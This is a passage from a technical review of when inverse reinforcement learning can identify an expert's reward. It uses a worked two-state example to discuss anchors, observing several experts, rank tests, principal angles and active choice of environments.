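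A further experiment obtained g from data. Besides the expert's transitions, the researchers had a separate sample of states and noisy rewards from the same policy, without the actions. The average reward in each state is then Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a), so the observer can measure g by setting μ = π. With 5,000 trajectories in the extra sample, the mean squared error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. Like the farmland prices, the measured rewards add evidence about payoffs that choices alone cannot supply, but they must be in the same units as the entropy bonus.

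The assumed anchor was true in these experiments, so they test the estimators but not the assumption. According to the GenPQR paper, exact recovery matters only for questions that depend on the normalisation, such as behaviour under new dynamics or a new discount factor.

### Least squares as a convention

Belomestny and colleagues choose a reward by convention, without the outside knowledge that an anchor would supply. Their least-squares rule selects r₀, the smallest reward that fits, which gives the estimation problem a definite target. For a state with d continuous coordinates and soft Q-functions that are k times differentiable, they prove that the mean squared error shrinks as N^(−2k/(2k+d)), up to logarithmic factors, when the dynamics are known. With d = 4 and k = 2 this is N^(−1/2), so halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as much data. They also prove that no estimator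 can achieve a faster rate over a family of rewards with a fixed shaping function. Knowing the shaping would therefore not improve the rate, because the difficulty comes from estimating the policy.

### Absorbing states and exit options

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, combine a known value with a convention. They train a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. In doing so, the policy learns how log π changes with the action. Since V does not depend on the action, Q changes in the same way, so the policy determines Q up to an offset b(s) for each state.

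The method then sets the offset in two ways. It requires Q to be zero in absorbing states, where an episode has ended, which fixes the offset in those states only. Elsewhere it minimises the squared reward that Q implies, as IQ-Learn does, along with a small penalty on b(s) itself, and these two terms determine the offset. In the two-state example, which has no absorbing state, the squared-reward term on the expert's data would again select r₀.

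On six simulated mazes and manipulation tasks, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Training was typically two to three times faster than with the fastest alternative, because the method doesn't alternate between improving a reward and improving a policy. Results worsened when Chen and colleagues removed the offset. In theory, an offset in ordinary states does not change the best policy in the original environment, but a wrong value at the end of an episode does. The offset may therefore help partly by correcting values at the ends of episodes and partly by making the rewards easier to learn from. None of the tests changed the environment's dynamics.

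An absorbing state is much more informative if the expert can reach it from every state by an action with a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any point. The study sets the reward for stopping, and the value of everything afterwards, to zero. This makes stopping an anchor action and reduces the equation for V to V(s) = −log π(stop|s). Where 5% of readers stop, the value of the story ahead is log 20, or about 3.0, and where 20% stop it is about 1.6. Lee and colleagues use this anchor to recover rewards that depend on the action with AIRL, whose state-only version cannot represent them.

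Setting the payoff of stopping to zero is correct up to a constant if readers' alternatives are equally good whichever instalment they have reached, but wrong if stopping at a cliffhanger is unpleasant in itself. Lee and colleagues use the model to study which instalments a publisher should charge for. A price subtracts an amount from the payoff of reading on, so once readers' sensitivity to price is known, a wrong value for stopping would not affect the predicted response. It could affect a prediction of what readers would do if the publisher reordered the instalments.

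## Experts observed in several environments or with several discount factors

An anchor uses outside information to fix the values that one expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. A second expert with the same reward can fix them through behaviour alone, provided it faces different dynamics or has a different discount factor. Each expert's policy has its own family of rewards that fit it, and the true reward must belong to both families.

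### Where two families meet

Let the two experts have dynamics P₁ and P₂, discounts γ₁ and γ₂, and policies π₁ and π₂. By the formula for behaviour-equivalent rewards, there are functions v₁ and v₂ for which, in every state and for every action,

r(s,a) = log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')|s,a] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')|s,a],

where E₁ and E₂ average over next states under P₁ and P₂. The second equality gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. If two different rewards both fit both experts, the difference between them must be a shaping term in each environment:

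w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')|s,a] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')|s,a].

Constant functions always solve this equation. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if every solution has a constant w₁ or a constant w₂. They prove that if some reward fits both policies in such a pair, the policies determine that reward up to a constant.

In the two-state example, state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1 at any discount, so an expert with discount γ takes action 2 with log-odds γ. Every reward that fits this expert gives a bonus of δ for being in state 2 and a bonus of γ(1−δ) for taking action 2. Suppose an observer sees one expert with a discount of 0.5, who takes action 2 with probability 0.62, and another with a discount of 0.8, who takes it with probability 0.69. A shared reward gives both experts the same bonuses, so

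0.5(1−δ) = 0.8(1−δ),

and δ = 1, the true value. The taste for action 2 no longer fits, because it would have to be 0.5 for one expert and 0.8 for the other.

Observing the first expert before and after the swap gives the same answer. Before the swap, the bonus for action 2 is (1−δ)/2. After it, action 1 leads to state 2, so action 1 gets that bonus instead. One reward can satisfy both conditions only if (1−δ)/2 = −(1−δ)/2, so δ = 1.

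A second environment does not always help. Suppose an expert has a discount factor of 0.625 and its actions reach their intended states 90% of the time. Choosing action 2 then raises the chance of reaching state 2 by 0.8. Since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the higher discount factor exactly offsets the less reliable actions, and this expert makes the same choices as the first. The two families are therefore the same, and δ can still be any number.

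### The rank test

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check in its original form. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restates it as a condition on the rank of a matrix. Let P₁(a) and P₂(a) be the |S| × |S| transition matrices for action a in the first and second environments. The matrix is formed by stacking the blocks [I − γ₁P₁(a), I − γ₂P₂(a)] for all actions a. It has 2|S| columns, and the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when its rank is 2|S| − 1.

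The paper first applied the test to pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, where the matrix has 90 rows and 36 columns. The rank was 35 in all 100 cases. It then used a more realistic grid world of 100 cells, where the agent landed on a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. This pair of environments passed the test with a discount factor of 0.9, and so did two experts with the same noise and different discount factors. In both cases the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant, even though the true reward depended on the action.

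When only the discount differs, the rank test reduces to Cao and colleagues' condition for state-only rewards, which the environment with states A, B and C fails. If we subtract 0.4 from the reward for moving from A to C, 1 from the reward in C and 2.7 from the reward in B, experts with discounts of 0.5 and 0.8 both behave exactly as before. An expert with any third discount would behave differently, because the change leaves behavior the same only when γ solves a quadratic equation whose only roots are 0.5 and 0.8.

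The paper proves that no set of experts can determine the reward when part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, a farmer may like sunny days, but this doesn't affect which crop they plant, because the weather is the same whatever they plant. A bonus that depends only on the weather also doesn't make predictions of the farmer's behavior less accurate, as long as the weather stays outside the farmer's control.

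This suggests a weaker goal than recovering the full reward, which is to predict behaviour in a new environment. Every reward that fits the observed experts does this exactly when each shaping term common to the observed environments is also a shaping term in the new one. The paper also gives a rank test for this condition and applies it to a grid world where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. Adding experts who faced different mixes of wind reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth expert, but not after that. The reward inferred from those four experts was wrong, but it produced the optimal policy under a new mix of winds.

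The other application modelled a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity fluctuates. Observing two firms with different volatility gave a rank of 552, well short of the required 799. The inferred reward still predicted behaviour when volatility was 15 times the higher of the two. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment removed the ambiguity.

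### Nearly identical environments

A matrix can barely pass the rank test. In the two-state example, adding a second environment where actions succeed 95% of the time is enough to pass, but the expert's log-odds fall only from 0.50 in the first environment to 0.45 in the second. Estimating δ from such a small difference again multiplies any sampling error by 20.

The table shows how many choices the observer must record in each environment to estimate δ with a standard error of 0.1, pooling the choices from both states. The first environment is always the original one. The angle measures how much the two sets of shaping terms differ.

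| Second environment | Angle | Choices needed in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations swapped | 53° | 850 |
| Discount of 0.8 | 12° | 9,900 |
| Actions 95% reliable | 2.3° | 340,000 |
| Discount of 0.625, actions 90% reliable | 0° | No number is enough |

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that passing the rank test can, on its own, be very misleading. In its example, one of two states carries a reward of 1. The actions have no effect in the first training environment, and in the second they have a slight effect in one state only. The two environments pass the rank test however slight that effect is. Yet both experts are also almost optimal for the reward with its sign reversed, because they choose nearly at random under either reward. In a third environment, one action leaves the rewarded state and the other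 stays. There the expert leaves 34% of the time, and an agent trained on the reversed reward leaves 64%.

The paper replaces the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional subspaces. If each reward is a vector with one entry per state-action pair, the shaping terms of an environment form a subspace. The smallest principal angle between two such subspaces is always zero, because both contain the constant rewards. The next smallest, θ, is zero exactly when the rank test fails. In the two-state example, removing the constants from each subspace leaves a line, and θ is the angle between the two lines.

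Suppose that under the learned reward each of the two experts comes within ε of the best possible soft return. In any dynamics with the same discount, an agent trained on that reward then loses at most

ε / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward, where η and σ depend on the entropy bonus, the environment and the range of possible rewards. Replacing the swap with the 95% environment multiplies this bound by about 480, which is close to the 400-fold increase in data that the table shows.

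The constants make the guarantee weak in practice. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound contains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The paper states that its constants are large and describe the worst case. Its simulations do support the role of the angle. Two experts each crossed a grid with wind from a different direction. When the winds were stronger, the two environments differed more, and the learned reward transferred better to a third wind direction and to a windless grid with relabelled actions.

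A single expert guarantees a small loss if the new dynamics are close enough to the old ones that even the largest principal angle is small. The bound on the loss also grows with the square of the distance between the two most different rewards the observer considers possible, and the two-state example shows why. When reliability falls to 95%, a fitted reward predicts log-odds of 0.5 − 0.05δ for action 2. If δ must lie between −3 and 3, the prediction is between 0.35 and 0.65, a range that contains the true value of 0.45. If δ could be 100, the prediction could be −4.5.

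### Choosing which environments to observe

An experimenter who controls the environment can look for the one that reveals the most about the expert's reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an expert with a state-only reward and no entropy bonus, and separates two sources of ambiguity. The first is the choice of units and zero point, which does not affect the expert's behaviour, so no experiment can remove it. The second is the limited evidence from any one environment, which better experiments can remove.

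An experimenter who can impose any dynamics can use a simple procedure to place every state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent in each state either stay or move to the partner. The agent's choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and the same method finds the worst. In every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying and a lottery that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. The α that makes the agent indifferent gives that state's position on the scale. The experimenter can search for α in all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments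 are enough.

Because real experimenters have a more limited choice of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. It needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They tested an approximate version on mazes with 100 cells, in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. Every method that used a single maze had a largest error of at least 5.

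Greedy elimination relies on an expert who never errs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal experts, finite data and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their learner requests demonstrations in one environment at a time, chosen from a fixed set. It first goes through each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would add the most new information, measured by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Shaping terms don't affect this measure because they don't change the expert's behaviour.

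After the warm-up, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the number of environments, so adding redundant ones lengthens only the warm-up. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for differences in reward that cannot be detected in any of the available environments. More demonstrations do not reduce that term.

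Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, giving each learner ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, first when the training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and then when some were far more distinctive than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
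|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier active method (Buening and colleagues) | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| GAIL in one environment | 0.266 | 0.961 |

Active choice matters mainly when the environments are uneven. In the lower rows, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's policy. The warm-up, which the theory requires, slightly hurt performance. Villin and colleagues could not compute its proper length and set it to a third of the demonstrations.

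In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals. An expert who wanders evenly through such a maze reveals that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Often the observer has expert demonstrations from one environment but only non-expert records from the environment where the new policy will run. Those records show the new dynamics but contain no information about the reward, so the reward still needs an anchor. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how best to combine the two datasets once the anchor is fixed.

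Hao and colleagues solve the Bellman equations for both environments together, as a single saddle-point problem. The obvious alternative is to estimate the reward first and then treat it as known, but any error left from solving the first stage's Bellman equation then passes straight into the reward used in the second. Near the solution, the joint problem adds a correction to the new environment's Bellman equation that cancels, to first order, the leftover error's effect on the inferred reward. It does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics.

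The comparison used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, with "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 expert episodes, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the new environment's soft values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the resulting policy's loss barely fell, from 0.171 to 0.168. With unlimited data the two methods have the same solution, so a wrong anchor causes the same error in both.

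### Unknown discounts

The calculation with discounts of 0.5 and 0.8 assumed that the observer knew them. Suppose the observer instead assigns 0.8 to the impatient expert and 0.5 to the patient one. A bonus of 1.3 for action 2 and a penalty of 1 for being in state 2 then fit both experts, since 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 for the impatient expert and 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 for the patient one. The observer wrongly concludes that both experts dislike state 2, when they actually prefer it.

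*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a state-only reward and differ only in their unknown discounts. It shows that with wrong discounts there may be no reward that fits, or exactly one, which is wrong. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discounts tested had its own perfectly fitting reward, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. In that problem and two others, with three experts, only the true discounts allowed any fit. Each extra expert adds |S||A| equations but only |S| unknown values and one unknown discount.

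Having enough equations does not guarantee identification, though. In the two-state example, a reward with bonuses of δ for state 2 and b for action 2 gives log-odds of b + γδ. Changing b and δ can therefore offset any rescaling of the discounts that keeps them between 0 and 1, however many experts there are. Even restricting the reward to depend only on the state leaves their scale undetermined, because discounts of 0.25 and 0.4 with δ = 2 fit as well as the true values.

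### When the reward is not the same

All the results that combine several experts assume the experts share one reward, and most also assume the entropy weight is known. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests watching one expert adapt as the environment changes. A shared reward is more plausible in that case than when the experts are different people.

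If the assumption fails, the observer may infer a reward that no expert has. Suppose the expert observed before the swap values state 2 half as much as the expert observed after it. Their log-odds for action 2 are 0.5 and −1. The only shared reward that fits gives a bonus of 1.5 for state 2 and a penalty of 0.25 for action 2, although neither expert cares about actions. In the original environment with 75% reliable actions, the experts would take action 2 with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.62. Under the inferred reward, the probability would be 0.53, lower than both. The same error arises if the second expert has the true reward but half the entropy weight.

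Larger problems make it easier to notice that two experts have different rewards. With 18 states and 5 actions, two policies provide 144 independent numbers, while a reward has only 89, not counting its additive constant. Two policies that share a reward must therefore satisfy 55 independent constraints, and policies from unrelated rewards would almost certainly violate some of them. With finite data, a small disagreement between the experts could still look like sampling error.

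A reward written as r(s,a) can also change when the dynamics change, even if the expert still wants the same thing. Suppose the expert receives 1 for arriving in state 2. Action 2 earns this reward before the swap, and action 1 earns it after. Before the swap, experts with discounts of 0.5 and 0.8 both take action 2 with probability 0.73, and the observer infers a bonus of 1 for action 2. The rank test is satisfied and the inferred r(s,a) is exactly right for the original dynamics. After the swap, however, it still predicts action 2 with probability 0.73, when the expert would take action 1 with that probability. Observing one expert before and after the swap avoids this mistake. If that expert's discount is 0.5, the observer infers a bonus of 2 for being in state 2. After discounting, this equals the reward of 1 for arriving there, so it predicts the expert's choices under any dynamics at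 that discount.
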